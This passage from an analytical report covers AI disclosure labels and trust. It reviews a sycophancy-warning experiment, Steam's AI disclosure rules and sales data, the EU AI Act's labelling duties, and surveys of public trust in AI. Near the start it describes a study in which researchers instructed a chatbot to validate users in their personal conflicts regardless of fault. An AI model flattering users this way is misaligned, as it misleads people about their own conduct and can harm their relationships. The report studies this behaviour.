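If being exposed reduces trust twice as much as disclosing does, staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. The chance may well be that low for a student who used AI to polish one paragraph, but it almost certainly isn't for a company with an AI feature on millions of phones, because some users will test the feature and publish what they find. This calculation leaves out any duty to be honest, which doesn't depend on the chance of exposure.

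### Warnings about a chatbot's faults

Few experiments have tested both bare labels and more specific warnings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 2,610 participants. Each participant described a real conflict with another person to a chatbot and discussed it over eight turns. The researchers had made the chatbot sycophantic by instructing it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, whether or not it was.

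A banner stayed above the chat throughout, except in a control group that saw none. One version read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest version also said that this behavior harms people's relationships and well-being. The table gives each banner's effect relative to the control group, in units of d.

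| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Trust in its performance | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | No significant change | No significant change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| May agree when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| May agree when you are wrong, with harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The bare label had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. This is unsurprising, since people typing to a chatbot probably know it isn't human. The two specific warnings lowered trust slightly and made people a little less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Neither warning significantly changed how right participants thought they were, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

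Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change perceptions of the chatbot without reducing its influence. Their evidence is convincing for willingness to repair the conflict, where the effects are close to zero and point in different directions. It is less clear for people's belief that they were in the right. The strongest warning changed that belief by 0.09 and trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11, and only the change in trust was statistically significant. The two changes are too similar to show that the warning affected trust but not the belief. The experiment rules out a large effect on the belief, however, because the range of plausible values ends at 0.20.

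Sycophancy is also harder to guard against than a factual error. Someone who reads that a chatbot may give the wrong opening hours can look up the hours, but they can't look up who is right in a quarrel between friends. The researchers leave open whether their result applies to warnings that a chatbot may make mistakes. The trial with medical students suggests that it might, since such a warning made no difference to how they followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

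### How far the results apply to software features

The penalty for people who use AI probably doesn't apply to most software features. It depends on people expecting a human to do the work, and few expect a human to write the summary on a search page. In a passage quoted by Glessmer, Schilke and Reimann say that people trust a human who uses AI for a task even less than an AI that does it alone, because it is unclear whose work they are looking at. The penalty is more likely to affect a feature that replaces a person, such as an automatic reply from a doctor's office, or one that writes in a person's name. If an email program added "written with AI" to a message, the recipient might have a lower opinion of the sender than of the program.

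The experiments on labelled text are closer to search summaries and news digests, but their results also depend on what readers assume. Wang and colleagues put their label on what looked like a BBC page, where readers would expect a journalist's work. Readers would learn nothing new from the same label on a chatbot's answer, and the bare banner in the sycophancy experiment indeed had no measurable effect. Built-in features lie between these cases. Some people know that a model writes the summary above the search results, and others think that Google has copied it from a website. A label should affect people who didn't know more than those who did.

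The main difference between the product-label experiments and everyday software is that shoppers have a choice. Cicek and colleagues asked people whether they would buy something, and a shopper who dislikes AI can choose another television. When an update turns on AI summaries on someone's phone, they aren't deciding whether to buy anything. They may like the phone less, but the experiments didn't measure that.

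In nearly all these experiments, people saw a label only once or for less than an hour, and they rarely learned whether the AI had been right. People use a phone every day, and their own experience of it may soon outweigh a label, just as learning the right answer outweighed the displays that Warren and colleagues tested. People could also stop noticing a label they see repeatedly. Six of the 40 news readers overlooked a disclosure they had been told to read, and phone users get no such instruction.

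Most of the outcomes are also ratings, which measure trust, not reliance. Where researchers recorded behaviour, the results were mixed. Disclosure drastically reduced purchases in sales calls and slightly reduced how much people learned from health posts. It had no detectable effect on whether people clicked a link for more health information, and the pretend AI made no difference to how well students used a mouse. A company can't infer from a small drop in trust ratings, or from stable ratings, whether people will stop using a feature.

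### Is lower trust a harm?

If the goal is calibrated trust, a label that lowers trust may help when people trusted the feature more than it deserved. The sycophantic chatbot deserved less trust than usual, so the small drop after a specific warning was an improvement. The CDC posts were accurate and came from people, so the false notice wrongly reduced their credibility. The AI claim made students expect too much from an ordinary mouse.

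If a label saying only that AI is involved lowers every user's trust by the same amount, it helps some users and harms others. Suppose a feature is right 91% of the time. Losing a few points of trust would make a user who believes it is right 97% of the time better calibrated, but would make one who believes 85% worse calibrated. Such a label also doesn't help users tell a right answer from a wrong one.

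If the label leads users to reject 100 answers they would otherwise have accepted, and they choose those answers no better than at random, they will reject about 91 right answers and 9 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If the label instead leads users to check those answers, they keep the right ones and lose only the time spent checking. The extra source-checking in the news experiment is therefore more encouraging than the trust scores, whatever the readers' motives were.

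Most of these experiments can't show whether a label improves calibration, because their content didn't vary in accuracy. A label that made people more doubtful of wrong answers than of right ones would help them, even if their average trust fell.

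## AI labels in software stores and in law

In an experiment, researchers decide who sees an AI label. In a software store, whether a product has a label depends on how the developer made it, and the people who read the label may be about to spend money, so store data are closer to real life than a questionnaire. But labelled products also differ from unlabelled ones in price, quality and buyers, and these differences are easy to mistake for the effect of the label.

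### What developers must disclose

Steam, a large online store for PC games, has required developers to disclose their use of AI since January 2024. TechRadar's *Valve softens its stance on AI-generated content* (2024) reports that Valve, the company that runs Steam, announced the rule on 10 January as part of a change that opened the store to most games made with AI. Developers answer questions about AI in a form before release, and the game's store page shows customers a disclosure.

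According to Valve's *Content Survey*, the form covers two kinds of material. "Pre-generated" content is anything made with AI tools during development, such as a painting on a wall. "Live-generated" content is anything AI produces while the game runs, such as a character's replies to the player. For live-generated content, developers must also describe the guardrails that stop the AI from producing illegal material.

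Valve narrowed Steam's AI disclosure rule in January 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, developers now have to disclose pre-generated content only if it is in their marketing or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". Studios no longer have to disclose that they used AI to help write code. Valve's public guide for developers still listed code in March 2026, so some studios may have kept disclosing it. A label on a 2025 game may therefore mean something slightly different from one on a 2026 game.

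Apple and Google have written narrower rules for their app stores. In November 2025, Apple added a requirement that apps tell users and get their permission before sharing personal data with an outside company's AI. Since early 2024, Google Play has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Neither rule requires a general "contains AI" label on apps.

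Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an interactive AI system such as a chatbot, unless that is obvious. It also requires publishers to label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. The Act exempts such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Companies that provide AI systems must also mark the text, images, audio and video that the systems generate, in a form that other software can detect.

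These duties began on 2 August 2026. A law that amended the Act a few days earlier gave companies extra time to add the machine-readable marks, but only for systems already on the market. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the deadline for those systems as 2 December 2026, so the marking duty now applies to both old and new systems. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

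A machine-readable mark can be invisible on the screen, so it may not help the person reading an AI summary. It is most useful to other software, such as a social network that detects AI-generated images and adds its own label.

| Rule | What it requires | Error rate required? |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Disclosure of AI content that players see or hear, and guardrails for live AI | No |
| Apple's App Store | Notice and permission before sharing personal data with outside AI | No |
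| Google Play | A way to report offensive AI output | No |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Notice of interactive AI, machine-readable marks, labels on deepfakes and some text | No |

None of these rules requires a developer to tell users how often an AI feature is wrong. Valve's guardrails concern illegal content, so a game whose AI character regularly misleads players about the game's rules could still comply. Article 50 would require the same mark on a search summary with a 9% error rate as on one with a 1% error rate.

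Article 15 of the AI Act requires the instructions for a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, to state its level of accuracy. But those instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, not for the applicants, and ordinary search summaries and writing assistants are not classed as high-risk. The same amendment postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

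### Ratings of apps with and without AI

If app stores don't label AI, people who dislike it may not know that an app contains it. Kraishan's study of 1.48 million reviews is based on this idea. The 200 apps with AI features averaged 3.28 stars, and the 222 other apps averaged 3.87. Kraishan concludes that the difference comes from users who notice the AI and criticise it, and that unnoticed AI doesn't lower ratings and may raise them.

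The evidence for this is a series of regressions that estimate the difference in star ratings between apps with and without AI, using reviews matched on other characteristics.

| What the model takes into account | Difference for apps with AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −0.59 stars |
| Whether the review mentions AI | −0.48 stars |
| Mentions of AI, the store, the length of the review, the number of reviews and other controls | +0.41 stars |

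In the second row, the model compares reviews that mention AI only with each other, and does the same for reviews that don't. This reduces the 0.59-star gap by only 0.11 stars, whereas most of the gap should disappear if noticing AI explained the low ratings. The result turns positive when Kraishan adds the other controls, none of which measures whether anyone noticed the AI.

The control for review length is also questionable, because unhappy people tend to write longer reviews. Comparing only reviews of equal length hides some of the unhappiness the study was meant to measure.

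The paper's averages don't support the conclusion either. Reviews that mentioned AI averaged 3.42 stars, and nearly all of them were for apps with AI. Those apps averaged 3.28 stars overall, and about 24% of their reviews mentioned AI, so their other reviews must have averaged about 3.24. People who mentioned the AI were therefore slightly happier with these apps than people who didn't.

Another table contradicts the headline gap. It divides 200,000 of the reviews into six app categories. Apps with AI were rated higher in four, including assistants (3.61 stars against 2.68) and creative apps (3.90 against 3.13), about the same in utilities, and lower only in entertainment. Weighting each average by its number of reviews gives 3.71 stars for apps with AI and 3.30 for the others.

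That puts the AI apps 0.41 stars ahead without any controls, the same lead as in the full regression. If this table is right, AI apps had higher ratings even before the controls were added, so the controls didn't reverse anything. Reviews that mention AI would then be below average for AI apps, but there would be no low rating for them to explain. If the headline averages are right, the people who mention AI are the happier ones. The claim fails in both cases, and finding out which figures are correct would require the original data, which Kraishan offers on request.

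Counting mentions of AI in reviews is a poor way to measure awareness of it. The count misses people who know about the AI but don't write about it, and it includes reviews that use the word "smart", which people also apply to things without AI.

Of the reviews that mentioned AI and raised a concern, 34.8% were about privacy, 22.1% about accuracy and errors, and 18.9% about cost. A more accurate model would address only the complaints about accuracy and errors. Kraishan acknowledges that the data can't show whether AI lowers satisfaction or whether weaker apps are more likely to add AI in the hope of standing out.

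### Games that disclose AI

Steam is a better place to study labels because shoppers can see them. Of the games released there in October 2026, 49.9% disclosed generative AI, up from 1.7% in January 2024, according to the Japanese news report *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (松本, 2026). The most common use was for art. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, a blog post that counted 53,597 releases up to July 2026, fragwyz had projected that the share would reach about half in 2027 or 2028.

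Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, compared 166,745 English reviews of games that disclosed generative AI with 341,447 reviews of games tagged "procedural generation". Procedural generation also creates content automatically, but usually by following rules that a designer writes, such as how to lay out a new dungeon each time someone plays. In Steam's yes-or-no ratings, reviewers recommended the procedural games 86.3% of the time and the AI games 68.4% of the time.

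Players apply the procedural generation tag, often because they enjoy that kind of game and want others to find it, while developers apply the AI label because Valve requires it. A game that uses procedural generation badly, or in ways nobody notices, may therefore never get the tag, but a game with AI art is supposed to have the label however bad the art is. Some of the 17.9-point gap probably reflects this difference in how games entered each group. Comparing AI-labeled games with similar games that have neither label would be more useful for judging AI.

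The gap also varies a great deal between types of game and reviewer.

| Reviews | Procedural games recommended | AI games recommended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.3% | 68.4% | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 86.9% | 78.9% | 8.0 |
| Free games | 83.1% | 50.1% | 33.0 |
| Early access (unfinished games on sale) | 85.8% | 77.8% | 8.0 |
| Finished games | 86.8% | 65.7% | 21.1 |
| Reviewers with at least two hours of play | 91.0% | 79.5% | 11.5 |

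Judging by the percentages, free games account for about 36% of the reviews of AI games and 16% of the reviews of procedural ones. If the AI group had the same mix of free and paid games as the procedural group, its recommendation rate would be about 74%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 18 points to 12.

Even the figure for free games is puzzling, because among games that Steam lists under the genre "free to play", those with AI did slightly better than procedural ones (74.5% against 73.1%). A few free games listed under other genres, with very many angry reviews, might explain both results. Bazzaz and Cooper found that the overall pattern held when each game counted equally, but they don't report the size of the gap on that basis.

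They also used a regression to adjust for price, early access and playing time. It found that the odds of a recommendation for an AI game are 63% of those for a procedural one (an odds ratio of 0.63). This appears to apply to paid games, because the model estimates a separate, larger penalty for free ones. The 86.9% recommendation rate for paid procedural games corresponds to odds of 6.6 to 1. Multiplying by 0.63 gives about 4.2 to 1, or 81%. The adjusted gap for paid games is about six points, a third of the headline figure.

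Adjusting for playing time may understate AI's effect, though, because people stop playing games they dislike. If bad AI art makes someone quit after half an hour, the short playing time is part of that effect, and the adjustment removes it.

Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI, and those reviewers recommended the game 49.5% of the time. The remaining reviews must therefore have a recommendation rate of about 69.3%, still 17 points below that of procedural games. Excluding the reviews that mentioned AI would close only about one point of the gap. The other reviewers may have disliked the AI without writing about it, or they may have been reviewing worse games.

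Players may enjoy a game less if they believe AI made it. Bazzaz and Cooper describe their earlier experiment, in which people played short levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and the puzzle game *Sokoban* without being told who or what had made them. The players could barely tell AI-generated levels from human-made ones, but they rated levels they believed to be AI-made as less fun and more frustrating. The belief may have reduced their enjoyment, or their frustration may have led them to guess that AI made the level. Telling players at random that a level was AI-made would show whether the belief itself reduces enjoyment.

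### Does the label cost sales?

Some developers think the label itself harms them. Koselke (2026) reports in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"* that Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, called it a "Scarlet Letter of AI" and said it makes success much harder. Epic runs a store that competes with Steam, so Sweeney also has a commercial reason to criticise Valve's rules.

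A study by Game Oracle, a games market analysis company, seems to support the complaint. It covered 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% disclosed AI. According to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*, the AI games had about 53% fewer reviews than comparable games, after Game Oracle adjusted for the publisher, the developer's experience and the type of game. Game Oracle counted reviews from the first month after release because Steam doesn't publish sales, according to the company's own account, *AI in Games* (Burton, 2025). Games that sell more copies generally get more reviews, so the number of reviews is a common stand-in for sales.

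However, Burton tried to estimate how a developer's use of AI would affect a game's reviews, not how disclosing that use on the store page would affect them. The 53% combines at least three possible factors: the label may put buyers off, AI may make the game worse, and developers who use AI may differ from those who don't in ways that the adjustments miss. If Valve removed the label, only the first would go away.

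Differences between developers create a selection effect, which is a difference between groups caused by who or what is in each group rather than by the thing being studied. Suppose a studio with $5,000 uses AI because it can't afford an artist, and a studio with $500,000 hires three artists. The richer studio's game will probably sell better even if nobody cares about AI, because it has more content, testing and advertising. If both studios are making their second game without a publisher, adjusting for experience and publisher would treat them as alike.

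Game Oracle tried to work out how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. PC Gamer quotes it as saying that the factor would need to multiply the odds of AI use by 2.7 and reduce the number of reviews by 22%. But a factor of that strength can't explain the whole 53% gap in reviews. Even if every AI game had it and no other game did, the gap would be only 22%. The figures may instead describe what would make the result statistically uncertain. To explain the full gap, a hidden factor would have to cut reviews by more than half, which a small budget could easily do. According to fragwyz, the top 1% of Steam games earn about 94% of the estimated revenue.

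Late disclosure makes the penalty look even larger. fragwyz used archived copies of store pages to find when each label first appeared. Of the AI games with significant revenue, 22% added the label after release, many of them around January 2026, when Valve rewrote its form. Burton collected the data before then and assumed that developers disclose honestly. Burton therefore probably counted some successful AI games as games without AI, which raised that group's average and lowered the AI group's.

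Game Oracle also found that AI made no difference to low-quality games but a large difference to games by accomplished developers. The company attributes this to stigma. Another explanation is that weak games get few reviews anyway, so their review counts can't fall much. About 28% of the games that fragwyz counted had no reviews.

A simpler comparison by fragwyz gives a similar result. Among games released in the same month, AI games reached 100 reviews only about 55% as often as other games. The comparison doesn't adjust for publisher, experience or budget, so its agreement with Game Oracle doesn't show that the label is responsible. But the agreement does make it fairly certain that games with the label sell worse on average.

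### Objections that have nothing to do with reliability

Players who dislike AI in a game often have no complaint about how well the AI works. Bazzaz and Cooper had people read a sample of 600 reviews that mentioned AI. Some reviewers objected on principle, and one wrote, "If you can't pay artists you don't deserve my support." Another considered a game nearly perfect but refused to recommend it because AI had made some of the background art. Several planned to change their reviews if the developer removed the AI.

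Better AI art wouldn't satisfy these players and might alarm them, since it would threaten more artists' jobs. Their reviews are evidence about trust in the developer's purpose, one of the three grounds for trust that Lee and See describe, but not about trust in performance. Counting the reviews as doubts about reliability would wrongly suggest that a developer could win these players over by fixing errors.

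Other reviewers did complain about quality, citing hands with extra fingers, robotic voices and translations that nobody had proofread. These complaints are closer to the ones people make about everyday AI features, though someone could have caught these errors before release. A search summary is new each time, so nobody at the company has read it before the user does.

A reviewer who writes only "AI slop" may mean that the art looks bad or that using AI is wrong, and the people sorting the reviews disagreed most often about ambiguous reviews like this. The sample can't show which objection is more common among players, because the researchers set the share of negative reviews at 70% and included only reviews that other players had marked as helpful.

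Acceptance depended on what the AI was for. Players liked it when it did something a human couldn't, such as improvising a character's side of a conversation, and some criticised developers for not using AI to improve a poor translation. This is one reason to be cautious about applying the Steam results to office software. Few people believe that summarising a group chat on a phone takes work from artists or writers, but a feature that writes marketing copy or translates documents is more likely to raise that objection.

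### How developers word a disclosure

Steam developers write their own disclosures, which range from a few words to a full explanation. fragwyz compared the disclosures of 138 successful AI games (at least 1,000 reviews each) with those of 400 randomly chosen flops (fewer than 50 reviews each).

| | Successful games | Flops |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 22 words | 13 words |
| A single line of ten words or fewer | 13% | 35% |
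| Words that play down the AI, such as "assist" | 59% | 41% |
| Statement that people checked the output | 21% | 12% |
| Mentions AI art | 57% | 72% |
| Mentions AI voices | 24% | 8% |

The table can't show whether longer, more reassuring disclosures sell games, because a studio with a larger budget is more likely both to make a successful game and to have someone who words its disclosures carefully. In some cases the wording may be a result of success, since a studio whose game has attracted attention has more reason to explain itself. The experiment by Prajod and colleagues on short and detailed disclosures avoids these problems, but it was small.

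A vague disclosure that plays down the AI also carries some of the risk of being caught that comes with no disclosure. Bazzaz and Cooper found reviewers who compared disclosures with the games. One developer claimed to have used AI only for inspiration, and a player pointed to hands with three fingers as evidence that AI had made the finished art. Other players searched archived store pages to show that a developer had disclosed AI late.

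### How to isolate the effect of a label

Measuring a label's effect requires comparing the same product with and without it, which only the store can do properly. Valve, for example, could show the AI disclosure near the price to a random half of visitors to a game's page, and further down the page to the other half. Everyone could still find the disclosure, so the test wouldn't hide the use of AI. Because both groups would see the same game, any difference in sales beyond chance would come from the label's prominence.

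The test is feasible but needs many visitors. If 5% of visitors normally buy a game and a prominent label reduces this to 4.5%, the store needs about 28,000 visitors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The store should repeat the test on many games, since players may care more about AI art in a story game than in a strategy game that mostly shows numbers and tables.

An AI label could lower a game's sales while raising its ratings. Suppose 100 people buy and review a game, and 20 of them object to AI. If 80% of the others and 10% of the objectors recommend it, 66 of the 100 reviews are positive. If a prominent label stops all 20 objectors from buying, sales fall by a fifth, but the recommendation rate rises to 80%. A researcher who looked only at ratings would conclude that the label had improved people's opinion of the game, when it had only changed who bought it.

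To test whether a label changes people's experience of a product, the store should therefore add it at random after purchase, for example on a game's opening screen. The label then couldn't affect who buys the game, and the researcher could compare playing time, refunds and reviews between buyers who saw it and buyers who didn't. The label's wording matters too, and Kraishan proposes an experiment in which identical features are called "smart", called "AI-powered" or left unlabelled. This would separate people's reaction to the feature from their reaction to the term.

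For everyday AI features, the experiment also has to vary accuracy. A phone maker could give some users a summary feature with a thorough second check and others a faster version without it. Within each group, it could show half of the users an AI label. A third option could replace the label with the feature's measured error rate, which none of the disclosure rules requires. The researcher would then compare how often people in each group opened the original message when the summary was wrong and when it was right.

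Outsiders can't run such tests, but they could study games that added a label after release. They could compare each game's daily sales and reviews before and after the label appeared, then subtract any change over the same days in similar unlabeled games. The game is the same before and after, so budget and talent can't explain the difference. The main problem is that developers may add a label because players have just discovered the AI, so the scandal could cause any fall in sales. Games that added a label around January 2026 are more useful, because Valve's new form probably prompted many of those labels.

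## Public trust as use of AI grows

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, use of AI rose quickly while trust in its answers hardly changed. Unlike game sales and app reviews, which come from people who chose a product, these surveys of the whole population also include people who never chose AI but found it on their phone or search page after an update.

### How many people trust AI's answers

Many polls ask about AI in general, and respondents may think of a chatbot, a faked video or a robot. Questions about the information AI provides are more relevant to the reliability of everyday features, but their results depend heavily on wording.

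Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 US adults in March 2026 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and asked how much of the time they could trust information generated by AI. Only 3% chose "almost all of the time" and 18% "most of the time", while 49% chose "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 US adults in November 2025 how much they trusted the information AI provides. According to its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 5% had a lot of trust and 45% had some.

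Journalists could therefore report that either 21% or 50% of Americans trust AI's answers, though the two groups of respondents may well hold much the same opinions. Someone who finds AI useful but often wrong would probably choose "only some of the time" in the first poll, which sounds like distrust, but "some trust" in the second.

It is also hard to judge whether 21% is too low, because the right answer depends on which AI feature people have in mind. Google's AI Overviews got 91% of a set of trivia questions right, so people thinking of them ought to answer "most of the time". But a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, and someone thinking of those could reasonably answer "only some of the time".

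Question wording also affects survey results about specific AI features. About half of Americans who have seen AI search summaries trust them at least somewhat, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. But *Only 28% of Americans Trust AI Search*, an article in the marketing trade publication Search Engine Journal, reports the much lower figure in its title from a YouGov survey of 19 markets.

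Trust in an AI brand depends partly on whether people have heard of it. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, *Gen AI and News Report 2025*, 29% of people trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Gemini and 12% trusted Copilot. The institute attributes the lowest scores mostly to low awareness, so they don't mean that everyone else distrusts those products.

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that a fifth of people trust answers from AI chatbots, while 37% trust the news in general, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. In the UK, only 6% trust the chatbots' answers. Trust is higher among people who use AI for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of them trust the news it generates.

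### Use has grown faster than trust

Between Quinnipiac polls in April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, but trust in the information AI provides was largely unchanged.

Other surveys also show rapid growth in use. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Pew had changed the question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. This change probably doesn't explain the rise, because the old wording also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and given up.

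The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* found that 38% of people in nine countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 (cited in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). The 2025 survey covered six countries, so the two averages may not be strictly comparable.

Americans' views of AI have meanwhile stayed negative. Pew regularly asks them whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9% were more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). A year earlier the figures were 50% and 10%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

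Frequent users of AI trust it more than other people do. In NORC's survey, 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, but the correlation could arise just because people who already trust AI use it more.

NORC's figures allow a rough test of whether using AI builds trust in it. Between April and November 2025, the share of adults who used AI daily grew from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. If each group had trusted AI as much in April as in November, overall trust would have risen from about 43% to 51%. NORC measured trust only in November, so its data can't confirm that rise, but Quinnipiac found no such rise over a similar period.

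A likely explanation is that many new users still had the doubts that had kept them from using AI earlier. Average trust among users would then fall as more of them started using it, even if no individual changed their mind. Alternatively, using AI may have raised some people's trust while news about AI lowered other people's. Researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly to distinguish between these explanations.

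### Denmark and Romania

AI use and attitudes also vary by country. In the YouGov survey, 89% of people in India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates used AI to search, compared with 48% in the United States. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?* describes a Pew survey from spring 2025 in which concern exceeded excitement in every country except Israel and South Korea. A summary on Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries. The surveys' different questions and countries could easily explain the difference.

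*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark and Romania, the EU countries with the highest and lowest use of generative AI. In 2025, 48.4% of Danes aged 16 to 74 had used it in the previous three months, compared with 17.8% of Romanians, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

A global study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 1,000 people online in each country between November 2024 and January 2025. On a seven-point scale of trust in AI systems, Romanians averaged 4.1 and Danes 3.8. In Romania, 45% of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 41% in Denmark.

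These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that widespread use doesn't bring trust, because use and trust were measured in different samples. In the Melbourne-KPMG study, the only one that measured both, 62% of Romanians and 57% of Danes used AI at least every few months, and Romanians also trusted AI slightly more. That study asked about all kinds of AI, and 56% of its Romanian sample had degrees, compared with 45% of its Danish sample. In NORC's American survey, graduates trusted AI more than people without degrees. If the same is true in Romania, the average trust score for all Romanians may be below 4.1.

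Lucau and colleagues cite Danish surveys in which private use of generative AI rose from 33% in October 2023 to 62% in December 2025, while an index of trust in AI stayed at a low 0.41. Another Danish study found no connection between experience with AI tools and trust, but people who recognised the tools' limits had less trust in their reliability. Their trust may be better matched to how reliable the tools are, though the study didn't test whether they were better at spotting errors.

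In the Melbourne-KPMG data from all countries, trust in AI was most closely linked to confidence in the companies that develop AI and the rules that govern it. People whose confidence was one standard deviation higher had trust that was 0.62 standard deviations higher, other things being equal. The corresponding figures were 0.23 for perceived benefits and −0.08 for concern about risks. These are correlations between answers to one questionnaire, and someone who feels good about AI may answer every question favourably. But if confidence in companies and rules does affect trust, a more accurate model alone may not raise trust much.

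### Why people use AI they don't trust

People can start using a feature more without trusting it more, because their decision also depends on effort and on what they stand to lose. Suppose someone believes AI answers are right 60% of the time. A right answer saves 5 minutes and a wrong one wastes 3, so the average gain is

0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 minutes

Someone who thinks AI answers are wrong 40% of the time might not find one worth the two minutes it takes to open a chatbot and type a question, but might find it worth ten seconds of reading at the top of a search page. Moving the answer to the search page makes this person a user, even though they trust it no more than before.

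AI features seem to reach more people when software shows them by default. In Pew's February survey, 60% of Americans read the AI summaries above search results, 11 points more than the share who used chatbots. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had read one. Many of those who read the summaries presumably hadn't set out to use AI.

People also find AI convenient. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports for Gallup that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort. Gallup's tracker of AI at work, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that 65% of employees in organisations that have adopted AI say it has improved their productivity. These benefits don't require much trust in any single answer, since a rough draft can save time even if half of it has to be discarded.

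Gallup found in August 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 32% used it a few times a week or more and 16% daily. Some may use it because their employer wants them to, so their use is weak evidence that they trust it.

Many people may use AI only where an error would do little harm. In Pew's survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information and 20% for medical advice. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults about the coming elections, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But risk isn't the only reason for these differences, because more people look things up than need help with voting.

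People can also reasonably use a feature they don't trust if they check its answers. But in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, only a third of people said they consistently clicked through from AI search answers to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. For news from chatbots, The Decoder reports that only 4% regularly click through. Some people check in other ways, but many evidently read answers they doubt without checking them.

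Whether people rely too much on AI features depends on what they do with the output. Surveys count reading an AI summary as use, even if the reader ignores it. None of these surveys recorded how often people acted on a wrong answer, so a rise in use doesn't show how much reliance has grown.

### How much of the distrust is about errors

People can dislike AI without thinking its answers are bad. Pew asked Americans who never use chatbots about five possible reasons for not using them. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

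| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concern about use of personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Others might judge them | 3% | 11% |

Accuracy is clearly important, but it ranks third among the major reasons people gave Pew for not using chatbots. People could give several major reasons and averaged almost two each, so the table can't show how many would start using chatbots if the answers improved. Lack of interest may also hide other reasons. For example, someone who tried a chatbot, got nonsense and gave up might now say they aren't interested.

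Inaccuracy was a smaller concern in a study of nearly 2,500 Americans aged 18 to 28. eMarketer's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* reports that 79% worried that AI makes people lazier and 65% said it weakens critical thinking, while only 15% cited hallucinations or misinformation. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the 15% appears to be the share who named hallucinations or misinformation as their main concern, whereas people could agree with both of the other statements.

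Comparing groups also helps to separate doubts about accuracy from other objections. In Quinnipiac's poll, 19% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. But Labow reports that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats think AI is developing too fast. Since the parties trust AI's information about equally, the question about pace must measure something other than reliability.

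In Quinnipiac's poll, Gen Z (born from 1997 to 2008) trusted AI's information more than baby boomers did but was more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Among Gen Z, 26% trusted the information most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of boomers, and 81% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of boomers.

Concern about jobs explains the recent decline in public opinion of AI better than errors do. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Trust in the information AI provides barely changed over the same period.

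Privacy worries are also widespread. In Pew's February survey, 71% of adults thought increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure. Even an accurate email summary could worry these people, because the software has to read the email.

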